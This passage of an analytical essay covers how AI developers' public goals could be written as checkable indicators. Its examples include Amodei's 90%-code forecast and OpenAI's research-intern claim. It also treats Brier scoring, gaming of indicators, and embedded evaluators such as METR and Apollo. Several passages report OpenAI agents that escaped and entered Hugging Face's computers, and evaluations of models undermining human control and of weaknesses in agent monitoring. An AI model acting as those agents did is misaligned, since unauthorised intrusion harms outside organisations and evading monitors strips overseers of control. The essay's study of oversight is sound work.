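| Code merged at Anthropic (added to a shared codebase) | About 50% | No |
| Code merged by a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone ran once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Perhaps |

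The industry estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, Claude, which gave the forecast an F when The Information asked it for a grade. The other estimates come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

In the fall Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research concluded that the forecast was probably false even if charitably read as covering only Anthropic, and criticized Amodei for not clearly retracting the claim.

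Later figures did not settle the matter. In January 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny put the company's share at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was more cautious, reporting that as of May Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. May was fourteen months after the forecast, and outsiders can't tell from "more than 80%" whether Anthropic had passed 90%.

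In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the forecast had come true "at least at some places". He now described it as a forecast about lines of code, which he called "a very weak criterion". It is weak because AI can easily produce code that nobody would otherwise have written. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive. But a forecaster who chooses the measure after the deadline can usually find one by which the forecast came true.

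Amodei could have avoided the argument by adding one sentence: "AI will write at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges between August 11 and September 10, 2025." Anthropic could then have settled the forecast with a single figure from its records. The forecast would have been false by Redwood Research's estimate.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's Sam Altman set a similar public target in October 2025. He thought it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 (TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). A "true automated AI researcher" was to follow by March 2028, and OpenAI would "define what that means" (TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*).

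In March 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) that by an intern he meant a system to which people can delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". In July a senior OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks.

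On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to Pachocki's definition, so OpenAI didn't switch to an easier one just before the announcement.

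OpenAI also published an unusual amount of data. In mid-August its AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agents succeeded at more tasks in July than in January. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

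Those interventions don't show that OpenAI missed its goal, since its definition allows for human direction. But OpenAI never set the success rate required to meet the goal, or a limit on how much help the system could have. If the system completed 40% of three-day tasks with two corrections on each, two judges with all of OpenAI's records could still disagree about whether it counted as an intern. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

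### Drafting step by step

Forecasting platforms have rules for writing questions because they must settle them among forecasters who disagree and whose reputations depend on the result. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the "clairvoyance test", which comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. The writer asks whether someone who could see the future would be able to answer the question for certain. OpenAI's goal for September 2026 fails this test because it doesn't define what counts as an intern, so even someone who had watched every OpenAI researcher at work that month couldn't say whether the company had met it.

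OpenAI could have turned the goal into an indicator by settling seven things in October 2025.

The natural quantity to measure is the number of research tasks that the system completes, and the baseline is how long a person needs for them. OpenAI estimated the human time, but it would be safer to have skilled researchers do the tasks first and use only those that took them 16 to 32 working hours. If the quantity is a percentage, the indicator also has to define what it is a percentage of. Neither Amodei's forecast nor OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power did this.

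OpenAI could have set a threshold, such as requiring the system to complete at least 35 of 50 tasks with no more than one human intervention on each. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, but a developer that picks it in advance can't adjust it to fit the result.

Each condition added to an indicator makes it less likely to come true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model was safe, in which seven components all had to hold. Being 95% confident in the whole required being about 99.3% confident in each component. A developer that is 90% sure of each of seven independent conditions should give the combination only a 48% chance. If the developer writes them as seven separate indicators, outsiders can see which ones failed.

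The deadline "by September" could mean before September 1 or before October 1, and OpenAI announced its success on September 6, which falls between the two. Metaculus asks writers to give a full date and a time zone. The resolver also needs a later deadline for the judgment, because the evidence may take weeks to collect.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that a commitment should specify what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. This includes how to count unclear results. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Suppose agents succeed at 60 tasks, fail at 20, and have unclear results on another 20. The success rate is 75% if the unclear tasks are left out and 60% if they count as failures.

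An indicator should also name a second source in case the first disappears. If a source stops publishing, Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent, unless the question rules this out.

Metaculus never lets the author of a public question decide the answer. For its most important questions, it appoints a "Resolution Council" of one or more people named in advance in the question. A developer should likewise name an outside judge for each indicator, along with a substitute, since an organization chosen as judge may close before the indicator is settled.

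**Unclear cases.** In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. The bet specified a date and a price, but near the deadline it was still unclear what "regularly", "sells" and even "restaurant" meant, as Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts. The two had to choose an arbiter, who also had to make the question more precise.

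Longer definitions in 2016 could not have covered every case, because nobody can foresee every kind of restaurant. The forum post *Systematizing epistemics* describes an alternative, which is to state the general principle and agree on a procedure for deciding the details later. An indicator can do both by defining the terms most likely to cause trouble, stating its purpose in a sentence, and letting the resolver use that purpose to decide the rest.

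When a question has no fair answer, Metaculus leaves it out of everyone's score. It resolves the question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annuls" it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. This is fair to forecasters, who don't control the evidence, but a developer often does. The developer would have less reason to keep records if losing them could prevent a miss. An indicator should therefore count as missed if the developer fails to provide evidence that it agreed to provide.

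**Amendments.** Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once people have started forecasting, and usually notes any changes it makes. A developer sometimes has good reason to change a goal, as Anthropic probably did with its secure research prototype. It can then publish the new version as a separate indicator, while the resolver still judges the original. If the developer misses the original goal but meets the new one, readers see both results along with its explanation. The resolver could approve corrections of obvious mistakes, such as a mistyped date.

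An indicator's title needs as much care as its resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria do. Even precise criteria can produce an answer that most people think is wrong. The forum post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says this is not uncommon on Metaculus, where a technicality sometimes decides a question. For example, most people who hear that OpenAI has built a "research intern" will think of a person who learns on the job, while the criterion may be completing 35 out of 50 tasks.

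### Scoring probabilities

A developer that attaches a probability to each indicator tells readers more than one that only says it expects to succeed. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the indicator came true and 0 if it didn't, so scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Invented forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
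|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers will finish by June 30 | 90% | True | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| All staff with access to model weights will use security keys by September 30 | 70% | True | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| The new monitoring system will cover every AI agent by December 31 | 80% | False | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

The average is 0.74 / 3, or about 0.247. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so one confident mistake cancelled almost all the benefit of the two correct forecasts.

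On average, forecasters get the best Brier score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a developer believes that an indicator has a probability q of coming true, but publishes p. The score it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The developer can't change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating its belief, and it is zero only if p equals q. A developer that thinks the event is 60% likely and publishes 60% expects a score of 0.24. If it publishes 90% to impress customers, it expects a worse score of 0.33.

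A score is called "proper" if honesty is the best way to get a good score. A developer may still be dishonest if it cares more about impressing its customers than about its score.

The Brier score also doesn't measure how safe a developer is. A company that gives itself a 5% chance of securing its model weights, and then fails, gets an excellent 0.0025. Because a developer, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the outcome it predicts, the score can even give it a reason to fail. Suppose a developer gave itself a 20% chance of finishing a safeguard by June 30 and could finish it on June 25. It would score 0.64 if it did and 0.04 if it waited until July. A resolver should therefore report how many goals the developer met separately from its Brier score.

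### How slowly a record builds

Suppose a reliable developer meets 80% of its goals and an unreliable one meets 50%. Outsiders don't know which kind they are dealing with, and they see it meet seven goals out of eight. If the goals are equally hard and independent, the chance of that result is

- 8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 = 33.6% for the reliable developer
- 8 × 0.5⁷ × 0.5 = 3.1% for the unreliable one.

The result favors reliability by about 10.7 to 1. Someone who initially thought the developer was as likely to be reliable as not should now be about 91% confident that it is reliable. Someone who initially thought that only one developer in ten was reliable should now be about 54% confident.

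Each goal met multiplies the odds of reliability by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. Changing one verdict from a miss to a met goal therefore raises the odds fourfold. Anthropic met five of its seven closed goals by their original dates and wording, which would favor reliability by only 1.7 to 1. If its revised deadlines count, it met six, and the ratio is 6.7 to 1. The result therefore depends heavily on who decides whether a moved deadline is a miss.

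A reliable developer would need about 24 goals, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1. At Anthropic's pace of seven goals closed in eight months, that would take more than two years. Telling a developer that meets 80% of its goals from one that meets 70% is much harder, and would take about 90 goals to reach odds of only 10.7 to 1.

This inference fails when the goals are too easy. Suppose the reliable developer meets 99% of them and the unreliable one 95%. Meeting all eight goals then favors reliability by only 1.4 to 1. Meeting seven favors *un*reliability by 3.7 to 1, because a reliable developer would hardly ever miss such an easy goal. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a score is evidence for or against reliability unless they know how hard the goals were.

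The calculation also fails if the goals tend to succeed or fail together, or if the developer can withdraw some of them. An unreliable developer that sets 14 goals and meets seven can score seven out of eight by withdrawing six it is about to miss.

### Gaming, and what it costs to prevent

Managers lower their earnings forecasts so that they can beat them, and a developer can choose easy indicators for the same reason. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common flaws in forecasting questions about technology. Anthropic's goal of publishing a policy framework or explaining why it hadn't is an example, because an explanation alone would meet it.

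One remedy is to let outsiders choose the indicators. They would pick harder ones, but they know less about what the developer can measure and might demand something impossible or irrelevant. A developer also can't sincerely promise a result it thinks it can't achieve. As a compromise, the developer could propose twenty indicators and an outside group could choose eight.

To estimate how hard each goal is, a forecasting platform could ask outsiders how likely the developer is to meet it before the indicator's period begins. If they say 97%, the developer deserves little credit for meeting the goal. Outsiders will sometimes misjudge the difficulty, particularly of secret projects, but even a rough estimate is better than treating all goals as equally hard.

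An indicator can also draw effort away from things nobody measures. Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for how many lines of code they write. If it had publicly promised that AI would write 90% of its code, managers might have pressed engineers to use AI even where it didn't help.

Pairing indicators makes it less tempting to game them. Suppose a developer promises that its model will refuse 99% of dangerous questions about biology. It could achieve that by making the model refuse every question about biology. A second indicator could require the model to answer at least 95% of a set of harmless biology questions from students and doctors. But pairing doubles the testing, and someone has to find a suitable second measure for each indicator. Two measures can still miss a third problem, such as answers that are correct but useless.

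If the developer knows the test, it can train the model to pass it. Hiding the test can prevent this, but secrecy is hard to keep and hard to prove. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a mathematics test, from new, unpublished problems so that models could not have seen them in training. When OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models, outsiders learned that OpenAI had paid for the test's development. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until the day it presented o3. The score may have been genuine, but the undisclosed funding gave outsiders a new reason to doubt it.

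For a safety indicator, the resolver should pay for the hidden test with money that the developer can't withdraw, and should publish a list of who has seen the questions. The resolver also needs new questions for each round, since a developer can learn from running its model on the old ones. New questions are expensive if experts have to write them. Outsiders can't criticize a test they can't read, so the resolver should publish the questions after each round, unless the questions themselves are dangerous.

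### Effort, safeguards and outcomes

An indicator can measure how hard a developer tries, whether its protections work, or whether harm occurs. The table gives an invented example of each for 2027. In all three, the resolver applies the original wording even if the developer later revises it.

| | Effort | Safeguard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and baseline | The share of all chip-hours the developer uses for research in 2027 that goes to safety projects on a published list | The share of AI-written changes to its model-training code, merged from October to December 2027, that a human engineer approved first | The number of times in 2027 that its AI agents enter another organization's computers without permission |
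| Threshold | At least 10% | At least 380 of 400 changes that the resolver picks at random; engineers must also catch at least 16 of 20 harmless faults that the resolver plants | Zero |
| Judgment due | March 1, 2028 | March 1, 2028 | June 30, 2028 |
| Evidence | Data-center scheduling records, with different chips converted at published rates | The code archive and its approval records | Agents' activity logs, reports to regulators, and complaints from the owners of the computers |
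| Resolver | A named accounting firm | A named software-security firm | A named panel of three incident investigators |
| Unclear cases | A project that serves both safety and products counts as half | A change with no approval record counts as unapproved | If logs are missing for more than 1% of the agents' running time, the developer has missed |

The effort indicator is the easiest to meet, because the developer decides how to use its own chips. Like an audit of staffing, it wouldn't show whether the research was working. A developer could also label ordinary product work as safety work. The published list limits this relabeling, but someone has to decide what belongs on it.

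The safeguard indicator adapts Charnock and colleagues' suggestion that developers disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. Using a random sample keeps the amount of checking manageable. A developer whose engineers actually approve 97% of changes would almost always pass, while one at 93% would fail more than nine times in ten. The planted faults test whether the engineers read what they approve.

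This indicator could slow development or become outdated. Anthropic warns that human review will hold up AI development if people can't keep pace with the code that Claude writes. It also found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. If automated review becomes better than human review, a promise of human approval would preserve the weaker check. The indicator covers only three months, which limits the damage.

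The outcome indicator is closest to what the public cares about. A 2026 version for OpenAI would have proved false in July, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a year without such an incident is weak evidence of safety, because a developer whose agents have a 20% chance each year of causing one will still avoid it in four years out of five, on average.

Outcome indicators can also reward a developer for not looking for incidents. Metaculus warns about questions that lean towards one answer because establishing the other would take a lot of research. Here, the default answer is "no incidents" if nobody reports one, which is why missing logs count against the developer. If someone discovers an incident after the judgment, the resolver should correct it, as Metaculus sometimes does with its own resolutions.

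A developer that wants people to believe its pledge soon will have to rely mostly on safeguard indicators, because they can produce several results a year and are better evidence about danger than its spending is. It should still publish outcome indicators, since a serious incident would show that the safeguards had failed in a way the other tests missed.

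## Who could settle the indicators?

To settle most safeguard indicators, a resolver has to see a developer's internal records, understand them, and publish a verdict the developer may dislike. The table roughly compares six candidates.

| Candidate | Access to evidence | Competence | Independence | Speed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | Deep, if the developer agrees | Strong on AI | The developer can refuse the next visit | Weeks to months | Often donors |
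| Audit firms | Set by contract | Strong on records, weaker on AI | May want to sell the developer other services | Weeks to months | Usually the developer |
| Government institutes | Mostly by agreement | Strong on some risks | Depends on the government of the day | Weeks to months | Taxpayers |
| Regulators | Can demand it by law | Often short of AI specialists | Free of developers, but open to lobbying | Months to years | Taxpayers |
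| Expert panels | Whatever the parties provide | Depends on the members | Depends on the members' ties | Weeks, once appointed | Whoever appoints them |
| Prediction markets | Public information and what insiders trade on | Good at forecasting, not at judging | Traders can profit from a wrong verdict | Minutes | Traders |

A regulator can get documents that a developer would not volunteer. California's attorney general had to investigate to find what he alleges OpenAI concealed about its escaped agents. But he sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a court may take years to rule.

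Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have technical staff and public money, but their priorities can change with the government. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on helping American companies compete.

Audit firms know how to check records, but they may have other business with the developer. Accenture, a consulting firm that evaluates Anthropic, also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude.

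In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests about a 70% chance. The price can move within minutes of news, but someone still has to judge whether the event happened. If METR is the judge, traders are forecasting its verdict, so the price can't replace that verdict.

Some markets let a crowd vote on the outcome instead. In March 2025 the betting site Polymarket paid out on a contract as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, before it had done so. Holders of a digital token had voted on the result, and one reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes. A developer could easily afford to buy that many. Its employees could also bet that a safeguard won't be ready on time and then delay it. Markets are more useful for estimating in advance how hard an indicator will be to meet.

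### What embedded evaluators may publish

The closest thing to an outside resolver today is an embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer but for another organization. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

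Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and to be financially and operationally independent of it. It also works with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish than it gives METR.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organizations. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

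| Evaluator and developer | Task | What the developer can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks across the company | Some sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice (six people, four months) | Confidential information, and anything learned only from employees that OpenAI won't formally confirm |
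| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitoring | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior (six weeks) | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examine models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

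OpenAI can also ask the evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes a security hole that attackers could use. But a resolver must rule by a set date, so it should be able to publish its verdict on time and withhold only the details.

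The restriction on Transluce would seriously limit a resolver. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so a resolver that could publish only on released models might have had to leave them out. OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. In return, Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI declined and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

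In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz was glad the program existed at all, but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

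Outsiders can compare Altman's promise with what happened only because the evaluators are allowed to disclose the limits of their evaluations. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. A resolver needs the same right. Otherwise, nobody could tell a thorough verdict from one based only on what the developer chose to show.

### Four levels of assurance

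Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit can establish.

- **AAL-1** is the most thorough of today's practices. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge particular systems. The paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and covers the company as a whole, with less reliance on the company's statements. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
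- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** leave the auditor with still less to take on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Suppose an indicator requires two employees to approve any copying of model weights. At AAL-1, a resolver might read the company's procedure and check approval records that the company supplied. At AAL-2, it might choose the records itself and interview the engineers. At AAL-4, it would have to be sure that the company had no copy of the weights outside the system that keeps the records.

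For now, a resolver can catch mistakes and careless exaggeration, but it might not catch a developer that sets out to deceive it. The resolver should state the level of each verdict, so that readers don't mistake "the records we saw met the threshold" for "the company met the threshold".

The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse when their assumptions stop holding, because a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days. Expiry matters less for a forward indicator. A verdict that a developer met its target in 2027 stays true in 2028, although it may then reveal little about the developer's current models.

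### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

An indicator can be hard to settle even for an evaluator with unusual access. For example, Anthropic reaches one threshold in its policy when a doubling in the rate of AI progress is "observed or expected" and is plausibly due to AI automating research.

METR examined Anthropic's claims about this several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much.

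In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

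In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

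Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The table shows whether the observed rate had doubled when different rules are applied to METR's figures.

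| Rule | Figure | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the best estimate from Anthropic's test scores | 1.9 | No |
| Require the low end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 2 | 1.5 | No |
| As a precaution, require only the high end to reach 2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Use the best estimate from all developers' test scores | 1.4 | No |
| Use METR's overall judgment, which includes evidence it could not publish | About 2 | Borderline |

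The choice of baseline could also change the answer. METR noted that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Suppose its score rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 20 points a year afterwards. Compared with the earlier period, its progress doubled. But if its normal pace was 12.5 points a year, its later progress was only 1.6 times as fast as normal.

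Someone also has to decide how much of the doubling AI must have caused. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to only 1.8 times its earlier level. "Plausibly due to" AI probably allows other causes to contribute, but a strict resolver might disagree.

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in its S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already written that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

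### What an outsider could verify

Anyone can confirm that Anthropic announced it had met the threshold. An outsider could also analyze the test scores of released models, but might reach a different conclusion from METR. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at those models could see a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. A lasting acceleration looks more likely when the scores of unreleased models are included.

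Outsiders can't check much of the remaining evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on this evidence but not what the evidence was, and it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

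METR worked from interviews and Anthropic's records, and Brinsa reports that METR did not try the unreleased models. So outsiders know that a capable evaluator looked at the company's data and found a doubling likely. That is better evidence than the company's word, but it falls well short of AAL-4.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. An outsider might find this somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic had little to gain by agreeing that what it had reported earlier was too low.

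### Why "expected" is harder than "observed"

Resolvers may disagree about how to measure an observed doubling, but they can agree on a method and apply it to the same data. An expected doubling is harder to settle because it depends on what people at Anthropic believe. The policy would have to specify whose belief counts, how confident they must be, and when they expect the doubling. If the chief executive thinks a doubling within a year is 70% likely and the head of research thinks it is 40% likely, they could honestly disagree about whether the company expects it.

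The word "expected" lets Anthropic respond before the acceleration arrives, whereas waiting for proof could leave too little time to prepare. But it makes it hard for outsiders to show that the company should have responded sooner. In August its best estimate was just below two and its models were still improving, so a critic could argue that it must already have expected a doubling. Anthropic could reply that it thought its estimate was too high.

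Later events may not settle the argument, because a reasonable expectation can still turn out wrong. The announcement may even prevent the doubling by leading the company to slow down.

Anthropic could make the expectation checkable by turning it into a forecast. For example, at the start of each quarter it could give METR its probability that, over the next twelve months, its index score will rise at least twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. A probability of 50% or higher would meet the threshold. METR could determine the same day whether the threshold was met, and a year later it could check whether the score had risen that fast. Anthropic might still report 45% to stay below the threshold, but after a few years METR could see whether Anthropic's forecasts were usually too low. Anthropic has already let METR see forecasts of a future model's performance, so this would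 not require a new kind of access.

### Can a developer's guest be independent?

Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices and need its permission to be there, so the most obvious objection to letting them settle the indicators is that they will go easy on the developer.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fees. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. But an evaluator may still hesitate to publish a harsh verdict, because the developer may not invite it back and its staff may hope to work for the developer one day.

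So far METR has not been noticeably timid. It publicly rejected Anthropic's argument in May, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. This is encouraging, but METR has not yet had to tell a developer that a valuable model is too dangerous to release.

The evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit is discouraging. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three co-authors, reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. One group chose and paid their auditors as before. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors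 more for accurate reports.

Auditors in the ordinary group reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment. But other evidence also suggests that it matters who pays. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied thousands of audits of factory working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory was paying.

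A developer that can choose its resolver can improve its odds of being cleared even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five resolvers would each mistakenly clear a failing developer 10% of the time, independently of one another. If the developer quietly consulted all five and published only the best result, it would be cleared 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. OpenAI's protocols already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

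The Gujarat system could be adapted to AI. Each developer would pay into a central fund, and an independent body would randomly assign the resolver and have a second resolver repeat a sample of the checks. But random assignment needs a pool of qualified resolvers, and few organizations can judge a frontier training run, whereas many technicians can measure smoke. The law also required the factories to accept an audit, while a developer that dislikes its assigned resolver could leave a voluntary scheme. Requiring developers to sign a multi-year contract that they could not end after a bad verdict would help.

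### Secret evidence and unsettled science

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But a resolver could publish a ruling without revealing that account. The developer could be allowed to redact evidence, but not the ruling or the resolver's description of what was missing. A second resolver could study the same evidence and publish whether it agreed. The developer could also agree to release the redacted material after, say, 18 months, when it would be less useful to competitors. If the developer refuses, legislators may be able to get the material. Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

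Holding confidential data also makes the resolver a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. A small nonprofit that holds several developers' confidential data may need security as good as theirs.

The other main worry is that nobody has the skill to judge. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in the full title of their November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities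 are improving rapidly*, that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A forward indicator can avoid some of this difficulty because it is narrower than a judgment that a model is safe. A resolver can count how many code changes a human approved without knowing whether the model that wrote them is deceptive. Specialists can also test a safeguard by attacking it. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new ones. But developers and resolvers may favor whatever is easy to count and neglect the risks that Cotra has in mind.

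Several candidates could share the work. For Anthropic's threshold, an audit firm could confirm that the test scores and dates were genuine, and METR could estimate how much faster progress had become. A panel of three experts, named in advance, could then decide whether an estimate of 1.9 times was close enough to count as a doubling. If the panel split two to one, it should publish both opinions, because a bare "yes" would hide how close the decision was.
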